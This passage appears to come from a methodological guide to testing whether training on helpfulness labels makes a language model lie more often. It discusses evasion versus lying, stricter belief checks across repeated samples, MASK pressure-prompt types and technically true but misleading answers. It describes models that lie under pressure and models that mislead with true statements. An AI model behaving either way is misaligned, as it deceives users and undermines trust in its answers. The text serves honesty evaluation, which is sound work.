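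Even that comparison can mislead, because helpfulness labels discourage evasive replies. Suppose a model initially tells the truth in 30% of the examples, lies in 30% and evades the question in 40%. After training, it tells the truth in half of the examples and lies in half. Its lie rate has risen by 20 points, but it is still as likely to tell the truth as to lie, which is what would happen if the labels neither rewarded nor penalized honesty. A model whose beliefs become more consistent during training can also seem to lie more, because the test starts counting contradictions that it previously excluded. The developer should therefore compare lies with honest statements, using only the examples where the model held a consistent belief both before and after training.

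In two of their experiments, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic used a stricter test of knowledge that would suit this purpose. They asked each question 20 times without pressure and kept it only if the model answered correctly at least 75% of the time. They counted the model as honest on that question if its accuracy under pressure fell by less than 20 percentage points. Repeated sampling makes it less likely that one lucky or unlucky answer will be mistaken for what the model believes.

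The kind of pressure matters too. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of prompt in MASK, including requests to continue a draft that contains falsehoods and requests to write disinformation. If the model lied more on only those two kinds, that would suggest it had become more compliant. If it also became more willing to deny well-known facts or invent statistics in other settings, the labels would be a more likely cause.

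MASK counts only explicit falsehoods, so the misleading reply about Canberra being the largest inland city would pass. To find out whether the labels reward that kind of reply, the developer would need matched pairs of answers in which every sentence is true but only one answer misleads.
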